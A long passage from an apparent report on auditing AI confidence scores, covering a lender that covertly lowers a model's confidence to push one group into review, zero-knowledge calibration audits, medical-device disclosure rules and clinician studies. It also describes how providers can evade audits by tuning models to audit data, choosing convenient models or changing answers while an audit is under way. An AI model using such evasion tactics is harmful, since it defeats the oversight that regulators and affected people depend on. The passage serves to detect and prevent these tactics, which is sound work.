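The models in the previous section misreported their confidence without anyone intending it. A company can also distort confidence reports on purpose and present the resulting abstentions as good practice, since passing doubtful cases to a person normally is. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes how a lender could do this.

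In the hypothetical case, a lender wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Refusing them would show in its refusal statistics and invite a discrimination claim. Instead, its software labels them "uncertain" and sends them to a long review with demanding requirements, and many of them give up. Because the lender has refused none of them, a regulator who counts refusals sees nothing wrong.

Researchers have shown, in theory and in experiments, that a provider can lower a system's confidence for a chosen group without changing the system's accuracy. A check of accuracy alone would therefore miss the abuse.

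### Telling real doubt from false doubt

A regulator could begin by counting referrals and abandoned applications as well as refusals. If one group has a high referral rate, the lender can reply that its software has lower confidence in its predictions for that group for innocent reasons, such as a lack of similar applicants in the training data.

An auditor can test that reply. If the software's 60% confidence in its predictions for a group is accurate, about four in ten of those predictions should be wrong. If the lender has artificially lowered the confidence, nearly all of them will still be right, and the group will appear on a reliability diagram as a point well above the diagonal.

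For this test the auditor needs the model's true confidence reports on cases with known outcomes. The lender may refuse to hand over its model because it is a trade secret. If the lender runs the model itself and sends the auditor a list of results, it could make them up. The procedure that Rabanser and colleagues propose is meant to solve this problem. It has five steps:

1. The lender commits to one model, so that it cannot swap in another later.
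2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of past cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on every case and proves that each output came from the committed model.
4. The lender sorts the cases into bins by confidence and keeps three hidden totals for each bin: the number of cases, the sum of the confidence reports and the number of right predictions.
5. The lender proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every bin.

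A commitment keeps the lender's model and training data secret but makes any later change to them detectable. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) gives the example of a published hash, a short code computed from the model's weights and training data. Altering the model produces a different hash.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed model, run on these cases, stays within the limit in every bin. A lender can always complete the proof if its model meets the limit, and has only a negligible chance of doing so otherwise. The auditor learns nothing about the model except whether it passed.

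The arithmetic behind the proof is fairly simple. For each hidden number x, the lender holds a tag M, and the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ, which satisfy

M = K + Δ × x.

Suppose x is 3, K is 5 and Δ is 7, so the tag is 26. To claim later that x was 4, the lender would have to produce a tag of 33, which it cannot work out without knowing Δ. Tags can also be added together. If a second hidden number is 2, with a key of 10 and a tag of 24, the two tags sum to 50. This equals the sum of the keys, 15, plus Δ times the sum of the hidden numbers, 7 × 5. The auditor can therefore check a total without seeing the numbers that went into it. Real systems use keys far too large to guess, and multiplication requires further messages between the lender and the auditor. Comparing confidence with accuracy takes mostly addition, so this part of the proof needs little computation. Proving that the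 model calculated each output correctly needs much more.

Because the auditor learns only "pass" or "fail", a failure does not show which bin is wrong or who is in it. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the test on separate groups of applicants or demand more information. An auditor who can examine the model under a duty of confidentiality can make the same comparison directly, without a proof, and see every bin.

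### Why the overall error can look acceptable

Rabanser and colleagues tried their procedure on five prediction tasks. In the credit task, a model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers lowered the model's confidence for people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. This group made up 2.16% of the 9,000 cases in the reference dataset, or about 194 people. The model's accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8% overall, and from 93.6% to 93.7% within the group.

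| Task | Affected share of cases | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.16% | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 | 0.42 s |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.39% | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 | 0.73 s |
| Artificial data | 5.31% | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | 0.3721 | 0.033 s |
| Type of object in a photo | 1.00% | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 | under 333 s |
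| Age from a photo of a face | 22.92% | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 | 333 s |

Perfect calibration is rare, so an auditor has to allow some error. Rabanser and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.03 as an example limit on the expected calibration error (ECE). A limit of 0.03 on overall ECE would not separate the altered model from the unaltered one on any of the five tasks. The altered credit model would pass with an ECE of 0.0292, although its confidence in the affected bin is off by more than 11 percentage points. The altered income model would also pass, and on the other three tasks even the unaltered models would fail.

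With a limit of 0.02, an auditor would judge the loan and income models correctly but would still fail the honest versions of the other three. The limit has to reflect the typical error of honest models on the same task, which the researchers recommend measuring first.

The bin-by-bin test in the procedure is stricter than a limit on ECE. ECE is an average of the bins' gaps weighted by bin size, so it can never exceed the largest gap, and a large gap in a small bin may barely change it. The altered credit model fails a limit of 0.03 per bin by a wide margin. However, small bins can exceed the limit by chance. If a bin holds 100 predictions that each have a true 60% chance of being right, its accuracy will be more than three points away from 60% about half the time. An auditor who applies the same limit to bins of every size will therefore fail many well-calibrated models.

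In the credit example, the damage also seems to have spread beyond the chosen group. A model that picks between two outcomes always has at least 50% confidence in its choice. Since the model was right about 94% of the group, its confidence in those cases could be at most about 44 points too low. The group made up 2.16% of cases, so this could add at most about 0.0095 to the ECE, which rose by 0.0198. The rest must have come mainly from other applicants. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a model also becomes less sure about cases that closely resemble the targeted ones. This makes the abuse easier to detect, but it means some people outside the group would also face the review.

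Smaller reductions in confidence are harder to find. In the mildest version of the credit experiment, the affected bin was off by 0.0419 and the ECE was 0.0153. That version would also be less useful to the lender, because the group's confidence overlapped heavily with other applicants', so no threshold could single the group out.

### What the proof costs

At 0.42 seconds per case, the lender could prove the results for 1,000 loan applications in 7 minutes. At 333 seconds per case, 1,000 face images would take about 92 hours. The researchers measured the loan figure on a laptop and estimated the image figure. The proofs would require exchanging about 2.8 gigabytes of data for the applications and 1.27 terabytes for the images.

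Newer tools are faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one that takes 2.2 seconds per image with the image model VGG-16. At that speed, 1,000 images would take about 37 minutes. The comparison is rough because the face experiment used a different model.

Checking language models this way is still far too slow. According to the same paper, the tool needs 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a small model by current standards, so an answer of 100 tokens would take more than four hours. *zkComposer* (2026) measured another tool on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while producing the response took less than a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

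Some methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a check that takes milliseconds, where an existing proof system needed 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B. The check relies on an observed property of models as well as on cryptography. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends secure hardware for the near term. The processor certifies which software it ran, so the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The paper also advises that an independent body keep the record of the approved model, because an organisation that keeps its own record has a conflict of interest.

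Cost is therefore not a good reason for a lender to refuse this kind of audit of an ordinary credit model. An auditor who wants to test a chatbot's stated confidence today needs direct access to the model, or has to use one of the weaker checks.

### Covering the affected group

The test can find a distortion only if the reference dataset includes people from the group it affects. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the affected group from the reference data, detection became less reliable on every dataset.

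The lender could supply the reference data, which is cheaper because it already has suitable records, but it could then leave out unfavorable cases. Rabanser and colleagues would allow this only where the auditor can trust the provider to supply representative data, as in routine quality control. Data from the auditor gives stronger evidence but costs more to collect.

A large dataset can still contain too few of the right people. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use a standard bound for this. With n randomly drawn cases, the chance that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by δ or more is at most

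2e^(−2nδ²).

They calculate that 10,000 cases are enough to measure accuracy to within two percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. An auditor needs 40,000 cases to measure it to within one point. By the same formula, the 194 people in the affected credit group give a margin of 14 points. The formula is cautious, so the real margin is probably smaller, but it is still hard to draw firm conclusions from a group of this size.

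To get within five points for this group, the auditor would need about 1,520 of its members. A random sample of all applicants would have to include about 70,000 people to contain that many, and the proof would take over eight hours. If the auditor draws 1,520 cases from the group itself, the proof takes about 11 minutes. But the auditor must first guess which groups a lender might want to avoid. Age bands, districts, loan types and groups protected by discrimination law are sensible places to start.

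Lending is also difficult to audit because applicants can repay or default only if a lender grants the loan. The credit dataset consists of issued loans, so it has no outcomes for people who gave up during a review. If lenders have long discouraged a group, the auditor may find few usable records of its members, and those who did get loans may not be typical.

### Proving intent

A failed test shows that the confidence reports are wrong for some cases, but not that anyone distorted them deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the model was well calibrated before the lender altered it, and say a failure should lead to further investigation. Models are often underconfident without any tampering. The language models that Michael and colleagues tested, for example, were underconfident on easy questions.

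Earlier versions of the model can help an auditor tell whether the low confidence is deliberate. If last year's model was well calibrated for young applicants and this year's is not, the auditor can ask what changed and examine the training records. Even without evidence of intent, the lender has a defect to correct, because it sends applicants to a burdensome review based on low confidence that its own results contradict.

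### Checking the model that customers get

The proof covers the committed model, but the lender could use a different one on real applicants. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a way to check this in audits of group fairness. The customer and the company sign each exchange so that neither can falsify it later, and the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the question and the answer. Afterwards the auditor picks a random sample of these exchanges, and the company proves that the committed model gave those answers. The customer need not take part again, and the auditor never sees the private details.

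The number of cases an auditor needs to check does not grow with the number of customers. If 1% of answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. At 0.42 seconds each, proving 300 credit decisions would take about two minutes.

OATH records decisions such as "approved" or "declined". To catch the lender in this case, OATH would also need to record the confidence report and whether the applicant went to review. Otherwise, a lender could report confidence honestly but send people it dislikes to review regardless of the confidence reported.

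### Other distortions to rule out

A provider may want to overstate its system's confidence, for instance so that it can promise that few cases will need human review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that manipulated confidence can hide errors as well as deny service. The bin-by-bin comparison detects both if the auditor records the direction of each gap and also measures separation. A provider worried about liability has the opposite incentive, to report low confidence in every case, which would show up as underconfidence in many bins.

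**Tuning to the audit data.** A provider who sees the test cases in advance can prepare a model for them. Luck and colleagues found that such a model could score over 99% on the audit's cases and under 30% on new cases of the same kind, even though the proof was sound. Six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable to this. To prevent it, the provider should commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh cases for the proof. Rabanser and colleagues treat the reference dataset as public and do not specify when the lender may first see it, so an auditor using their procedure should add this rule. The auditor also has to keep the cases secret beforehand and avoid reusing them, which rules out public benchmarks.

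**Choosing a convenient model.** Models with about the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so a provider can train many and keep the one that suits it. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, tested how much this choice matters. Among models whose Brier scores were within 1% of a reference model's, at least one reversed the decision for 12.8% of applicants in a home-equity credit dataset and 48.5% in a smaller German credit dataset. Requiring the models to do well on several measures, including calibration, reduced these figures to 9.3% and 35.0%.

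A commitment doesn't solve this problem, since the provider does use the model it chose. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. The analyst would state in advance which models they will try and how they will choose between them. For systems in regular use, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the model that made it. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that requires pre-registration.

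A language model's confidence depends heavily on the prompt, so a provider that chooses the wording after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the best figure. The auditor should therefore fix the wording before the test.

Providers usually know when an audit is under way and can change their answers while it lasts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than users did.

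In an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, a provider could hide a one-point difference in treatment by changing just two answers. The auditor can include some cases whose true output is already known, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and cannot recognise the k known cases, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

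If the provider changes two answers out of 400, an auditor with five known cases would catch it only 2.5% of the time, and an auditor with 50 would catch it 22% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore add a second safeguard. The provider has to answer a much larger set of cases, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which often roughly doubled the chance of detection in their experiments. The safeguard worked poorly for small groups. In a dataset where the smallest group made up about 8% of cases, detection stayed very unlikely even with 50 known cases. For groups like the one in the credit example, random checks of real decisions are probably the better safeguard, because the lender has to decide how to treat the applicant before it knows whether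 anyone will check.

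## Medical devices: what makers must disclose about uncertainty

In the United States and the European Union, most makers of diagnostic software must show test results to a regulator or an outside body before they can sell their product. The binding rules mostly concern how often a device is right across many patients. Neither jurisdiction has a general rule that a probability shown to a doctor must be calibrated.

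### Binding rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device's file contains no calibration results, the maker of the newer one has little reason to produce any.

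A prescription device's labelling must give doctors adequate directions for using it safely. For most devices, a public summary must explain the basis of the FDA's decision. After sale, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. None of these general duties covers whether a device's probabilities are well calibrated.

The FDA can also set special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device. For software that diagnoses eye disease from pictures of the retina, makers must measure sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They must also measure how often positive and negative results are right, and give a confidence interval for each figure.

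A confidence interval is different from a confidence report. If a device flags 84% of 5,000 sick patients, its measured sensitivity is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 85%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured sensitivity, and a larger study would narrow it. It doesn't tell a doctor the software's confidence in an individual patient's result.

### The FDA's draft advice on uncertainty

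The FDA's fullest advice on the subject is a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Even the final version will not bind makers, who may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

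The draft deals with uncertainty in several places, and the recommended information would reach different readers.

| What the maker should provide | Main reader |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals for all performance estimates | Users, through the labelling |
| An explanation of what the output means and how to use it | Users, through the labelling |
| An explanation of any calibration of the model's output | FDA reviewers |
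| Evidence of how uncertain the outputs are, such as repeat measurements | FDA reviewers |
| The uncertainty in the reference diagnoses used for testing | FDA reviewers |
| The statistical confidence level of predictions, where applicable | The public, through the summary |

A maker that rescales its scores should explain this to the FDA, but the agency's draft does not recommend that every maker test whether its scores need rescaling. The draft comes closest in an appendix, which lists a calibration plot as one possible way to evaluate a continuous risk score. It also lists calibration analysis among the methods that software for predicting the course of a disease may need. It sets no limit on calibration error and doesn't suggest including the plot in the labelling.

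Repeat measurements show whether a device gives similar outputs when staff test the same patient again, perhaps with another operator or machine. A badly calibrated device can still give similar outputs, so repeat measurements are no substitute for evidence of calibration.

The FDA's draft includes a sample public summary for an invented device, software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to look for "Disease X". In an invented test on 25,000 patients in five health systems, sensitivity is 84%, specificity is 83%, and 55.3% of positive results are correct. The summary breaks down sensitivity and the accuracy of positive results by race, age, hospital and type of recording machine, which would help a hospital find the figures for patients most like its own.

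The sample has no calibration result, which is partly understandable because the doctor sees "presence of Disease X" or "not likely" and never a percentage. The software can return an error message when a recording fails its quality checks, but the summary does not report how often that happens, so a hospital considering this device could not work out how many patients would need another test.

American practice is less settled for software that writes answers in ordinary language. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device using generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. No authorised American product therefore yet provides a precedent for handling a chatbot's stated confidence.

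### Risk scores that escape review

Some software that shows doctors a probability never reaches the FDA's reviewers. Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
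3. It supports a health professional with recommendations.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

These conditions are law, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's non-binding view of how to meet them. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends telling the clinician the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs. The clinician should also get a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the results of clinical studies and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. When the software makes a recommendation, it should also show relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data.

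The FDA's list of recommended disclosures would help a doctor notice, for example, that a risk estimate lacks a recent blood test. But the FDA does not recommend showing how much the missing test could change the estimate. It also does not recommend showing calibration, such as whether 20% of past patients given a 20% risk had the predicted event, so a developer can follow every recommendation on the list without checking calibration.

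The FDA's guidance includes the example of a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. Another example is a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against either, provided that only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the agency had treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The Congressional Research Service describes the recent changes as somewhat deregulatory.

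Urgency can bring a program back under review. If the heart program predicted events in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it, because a doctor would be unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the prediction. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), written by two people who work at the agency, lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as another example. It links time pressure to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when people are in a hurry.

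The distinction makes sense as a way to limit immediate harm, but it does not reflect how much a decision depends on calibration. A surgeon and a patient may decide against a transplant because the program gives a 30% risk of death within a year. They have time to ask questions, but they cannot tell from a description of the algorithm whether the figure should have been 15%. They need results from earlier patients to check that. The wrist software would not qualify for the exclusion because it analyses an image.

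### What the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation binds makers directly. Annex I requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and makers must state the limits of their accuracy. The instructions for use must include the device's performance characteristics, remaining risks, intended users and target patients. If the device has a measuring function, they must also state the accuracy the maker claims.

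The duty to state limits of accuracy is broader than anything in the general American rules, but it lets the maker choose the measure. A company could report the wrist software's sensitivity and specificity and say nothing about its confidence percentages. Article 7 may help, because it prohibits labelling, instructions and advertising that may mislead users about a device's performance. If a company advertises "90% confidence" and knows that such results are right only 70% of the time, a regulator could reasonably argue that the claim is misleading. The argument is weaker if the number appears only on the screen and the instructions call it a "relative score".

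Makers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation, and for most diagnostic software an outside organization called a notified body checks the file. The public sees much less, because only makers of implants and class III devices, the highest risk class, must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. Software that informs diagnosis falls into class IIa unless a wrong decision could cause serious harm, so makers of much of this software don't have to publish a summary.

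Scientific papers do not reliably supply the missing information. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published evidence on 100 AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed study of effectiveness for 64 of them. A hospital that wants calibration results for a European product will usually have to ask the maker, and should do so before signing a contract. The AI Act adds duties for many of these products.

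### IDx-DR and the patients who get no result

IDx-DR is a good example of how a maker can report abstention. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, without showing a probability. If the photographs are not good enough, it gives neither recommendation.

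*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes recruited at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of their eyes. For 852 patients, there was a reference diagnosis to compare with the software's.

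| Measure | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share who got a result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% |

The paper's headline figures are slightly different, at 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, because they correct for how the researchers recruited some patients.

The first row matters because the other two cover only patients who got a result. A maker can improve its accuracy figures by having the software refuse difficult cases. The FDA warns about this in its 2025 draft, using the example of two hypothetical skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model. One app rejects more photographs as poor quality, and it appears more accurate because many of those photographs are good pictures of difficult cases.

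Suppose two apps use the same model and each receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of them difficult. The model is right on 95% of the easy photographs and 60% of the difficult ones. The first app accepts every photograph and gets 855 + 60 = 915 right, an accuracy of 91.5%. The second rejects the difficult photographs and gets 855 of the remaining 900 right, or 95%. The FDA recommends checking how many cases the software discards and then recalculating as if it had got them all wrong. On that basis, the second app gets 855 out of 1,000 right, or 85.5%, which is lower than the first app's accuracy.

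The same check on IDx-DR has to account for the 33 patients who got no result. If all of them had the disease and the software had missed it, sensitivity would fall to 173 ÷ 231, or 74.9%. If all were healthy and the software had flagged them, specificity would fall to 556 ÷ 654, or 85.0%. These cases cannot both be true, and each is very unlikely. But readers can calculate these limits only because the trial reported how many patients got no result.

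This worst case is also harsher than what happens in a well-run clinic. A patient whose photographs fail should see an eye specialist, so an abstention usually leads to an extra appointment. The consequences would be much worse if the clinic sent the patient home. An auditor therefore needs to know what staff do after an abstention as well as how often abstentions occur.

The trial also gives doctors something close to a calibrated confidence report. Of the 238 positive results, 173 (73%) were right, as were 556 (96%) of the 581 negative results. A doctor can tell a patient with a positive result that about three in four such results are correct, if the clinic's patients resemble those in the trial. But the software gives everyone with a positive result the same recommendation, so the doctor cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one.

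### A device that shows a percentage

ProFound AI, made by the American company iCAD, marks suspicious areas on three-dimensional mammograms and gives a percentage score to each area and to the whole examination. A radiologist can use the scores to decide which marks to examine more closely.

*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Conant, Toledano and colleagues, 2019) reports the study that supported the software's clearance. Twenty-four radiologists read 260 examinations with and without the software. With it, their average AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.852, and their reading time fell by about half. This is good evidence that the software helped them under test conditions.

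The FDA's public summary also relies on separation, sensitivity, specificity and reading time, which don't measure whether an area marked 80% has an 80% chance of being cancer. The study was also a poor setting for testing calibration, because 65 of the 260 examinations contained cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

A relative score can still help sort cases. But if a maker has not tested the score as a probability, it would be safer to use a scale that does not look like a probability, such as 1 to 10, and to explain the scale in the labelling.

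IDx-DR has two possible outputs, each with a measured success rate. It therefore discloses more about the reliability of each output than a device that gives a percentage score, even though the score appears more informative. The score has many possible values, and the maker would need enough cases at each level to measure its reliability.

### Whether the number improves decisions

A calibrated probability is useful only if doctors make better decisions with it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases and gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers varied two things, whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. This produced four conditions:

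| | Without AI probabilities | With AI probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Without clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **With clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a finding was present or absent, but worse when it gave an uncertain probability. Most disclosure rules would encourage honest reporting of that uncertainty.

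Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the prediction as independent of what they had already seen.

As an example of the second mistake, suppose 10% of similar patients have a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI also reports evidence that multiplies the odds by four. If that evidence were independent of the shadow, the odds would become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its report adds almost nothing, and the probability is still close to 31%. Calibrating the AI's probability would not prevent the doctor from counting the shadow twice, because a calibrated probability can still be based on evidence the doctor has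 already considered.

Given these mistakes, the researchers conclude that assigning a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone would usually be better than having the radiologist use the AI's prediction. This supports abstention, where the software handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the radiologist without a number. The argument depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes, which training or a better display might reduce.

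*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of 140 radiologists from the same project, found that the effect of AI assistance differed widely between people. Years of experience and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. The AI's errors had a strong effect, making the radiologists' own assessments worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will catch a misleading probability.

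Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a different group in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written case descriptions. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing a standard AI model's scores raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Seeing scores from a deliberately biased model, which for example gave older patients a high score for pneumonia whatever their condition, lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not remove the harm.

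These experiments used past or written cases. Doctors may take more care with a patient in front of them, though they may also have less time. The results are still consistent enough to show that displaying a probability can cause harm even when a doctor makes the final decision.

The FDA's draft partly addresses this. For software that assists doctors, the FDA says studies should often measure how well the doctor and device perform together, and it recommends checking that users understand the output. Such a study can show that a product helps, as ProFound AI's did, without showing whether the percentages contributed. To find out, the maker would have to test the same product with the percentages switched off. The comparison would use the same radiologists and cases and require no new technology, so cost is not a strong reason to avoid it.

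### Calibration in another hospital, or a few years later

A probability that helps doctors at one hospital can mislead them at another if the disease is rarer or more common there. In the FDA's invented example of a device that detects Disease X, 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the device correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136, so a positive result is right 55% of the time.

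Now suppose a second hospital uses the same device, running the same software, on 1,000 patients, of whom only 5% have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the device correctly flags 42 of the 50 sick patients and wrongly flags about 162 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 21% of positive results are correct. If the screen showed "55% likely" next to each positive result, the figure would be calibrated in the first hospital and 34 points too high in the second.

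*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis score from the medical records company Epic. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system, the AUROC was 0.63, and the score was poorly calibrated. The software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. A Michigan doctor who relied on the company's figures would have trusted the score far too much.

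Time has a similar effect. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models using records from American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients from the next nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model in the first section, also increasingly overestimated risk.

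The FDA recognises that testing before sale cannot completely control the risk that a device's performance will decline in use. It recommends that makers watch for changes in patients, disease rates, input data and the way staff use the device. It adds that users may not notice the decline when a process is highly automated, or when the person who sees the prediction does not see what happens to the patient. The sample summary for Disease X includes a one-month trial at each new site and an automatic performance check every six months.

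Monitoring plans are voluntary for most devices. The FDA generally does not require one in a 510(k) application unless a special control for that type of device does. For high-risk devices, it can make a plan a condition of approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after sale, though some argue that its existing powers are enough.

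The EU's rules are stricter about monitoring in general. Makers must collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. They must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least once a year for classes IIb and III. The regulation does not specifically require them to measure calibration, so a notified body would have to ask for it.

Hospitals can do part of this work themselves. A hospital needs roughly 140 results marked 90%, with confirmed outcomes, to measure how often such results are right to within about five percentage points. These outcomes are hard to collect because a child whom the wrist software clears will usually go home without a second X-ray, and the hospital may never hear about a missed fracture. It would have to follow up a random sample of cleared patients or have a specialist reread their images.

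If the check shows that the percentages are inaccurate, the maker can often correct them with a simple rescaling. In the United States, a change to an authorised device may need a new application, which could discourage small corrections. But a maker can include a plan for future changes in its original application, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, and then make those changes without applying again. Recalibration for new hospitals seems well suited to such a plan, because the maker can state in advance what data it will use, how it will adjust the scores and what result would count as a failure.

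## Credit scoring, where reported probabilities are already tested

A bank that lends to a business estimates the chance that the business will default within a year. This probability of default (PD) is a confidence report, since a PD of 2% means the bank is 98% confident that the borrower will not default. Large banks in the euro area that use their own PD models must compare their estimates with actual defaults every year and send the comparison to their supervisor, while no general rule requires medical device makers to compare their percentages with results.

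Supervisors check probabilities of default (PDs) because they affect how much capital a bank needs, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission puts its own PDs into an international formula. A lower PD means less capital, so the bank gains from reporting PDs that are too low. For €100 million of company loans with an average term of two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% of any loan that defaulted, the formula gives about €9.2 million of capital at a PD of 2% and €10.3 million at a PD of 3%.

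### Long-run averages and a margin for error

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), requires banks to estimate a probability of default (PD) for each grade of borrowers with similar risk. Banks must base this estimate on the long-run average of the grade's one-year default rates, and at least one data source must cover five years or more.

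Suppose that 1.2%, 1.5%, 3.4%, 2.2% and 1.7% of a grade's borrowers defaulted in five successive years, an average of 2%. A PD of 2% would have been too low in two of those years and too high in the other three, but it would still be calibrated as banking rules use the term. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed guidance on the regulation, defines calibration as making PDs correspond to the long-run average default rate, so a single bad year does not show that a PD is wrong.

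Five years of data give only a rough estimate of that average. In the example, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true long-run rate, is about 0.4 percentage points. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) therefore require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their best estimate, to cover ordinary estimation error and known flaws in the data or method. A bank that added one standard error would report 2.4% instead of 2%. The regulation also requires a larger margin if the bank has changed its lending standards or rating system, because past borrowers may then be a poor guide to new ones. In a discussion paper, the EBA (2026) has since raised the possibility of calculating the margin more simply.

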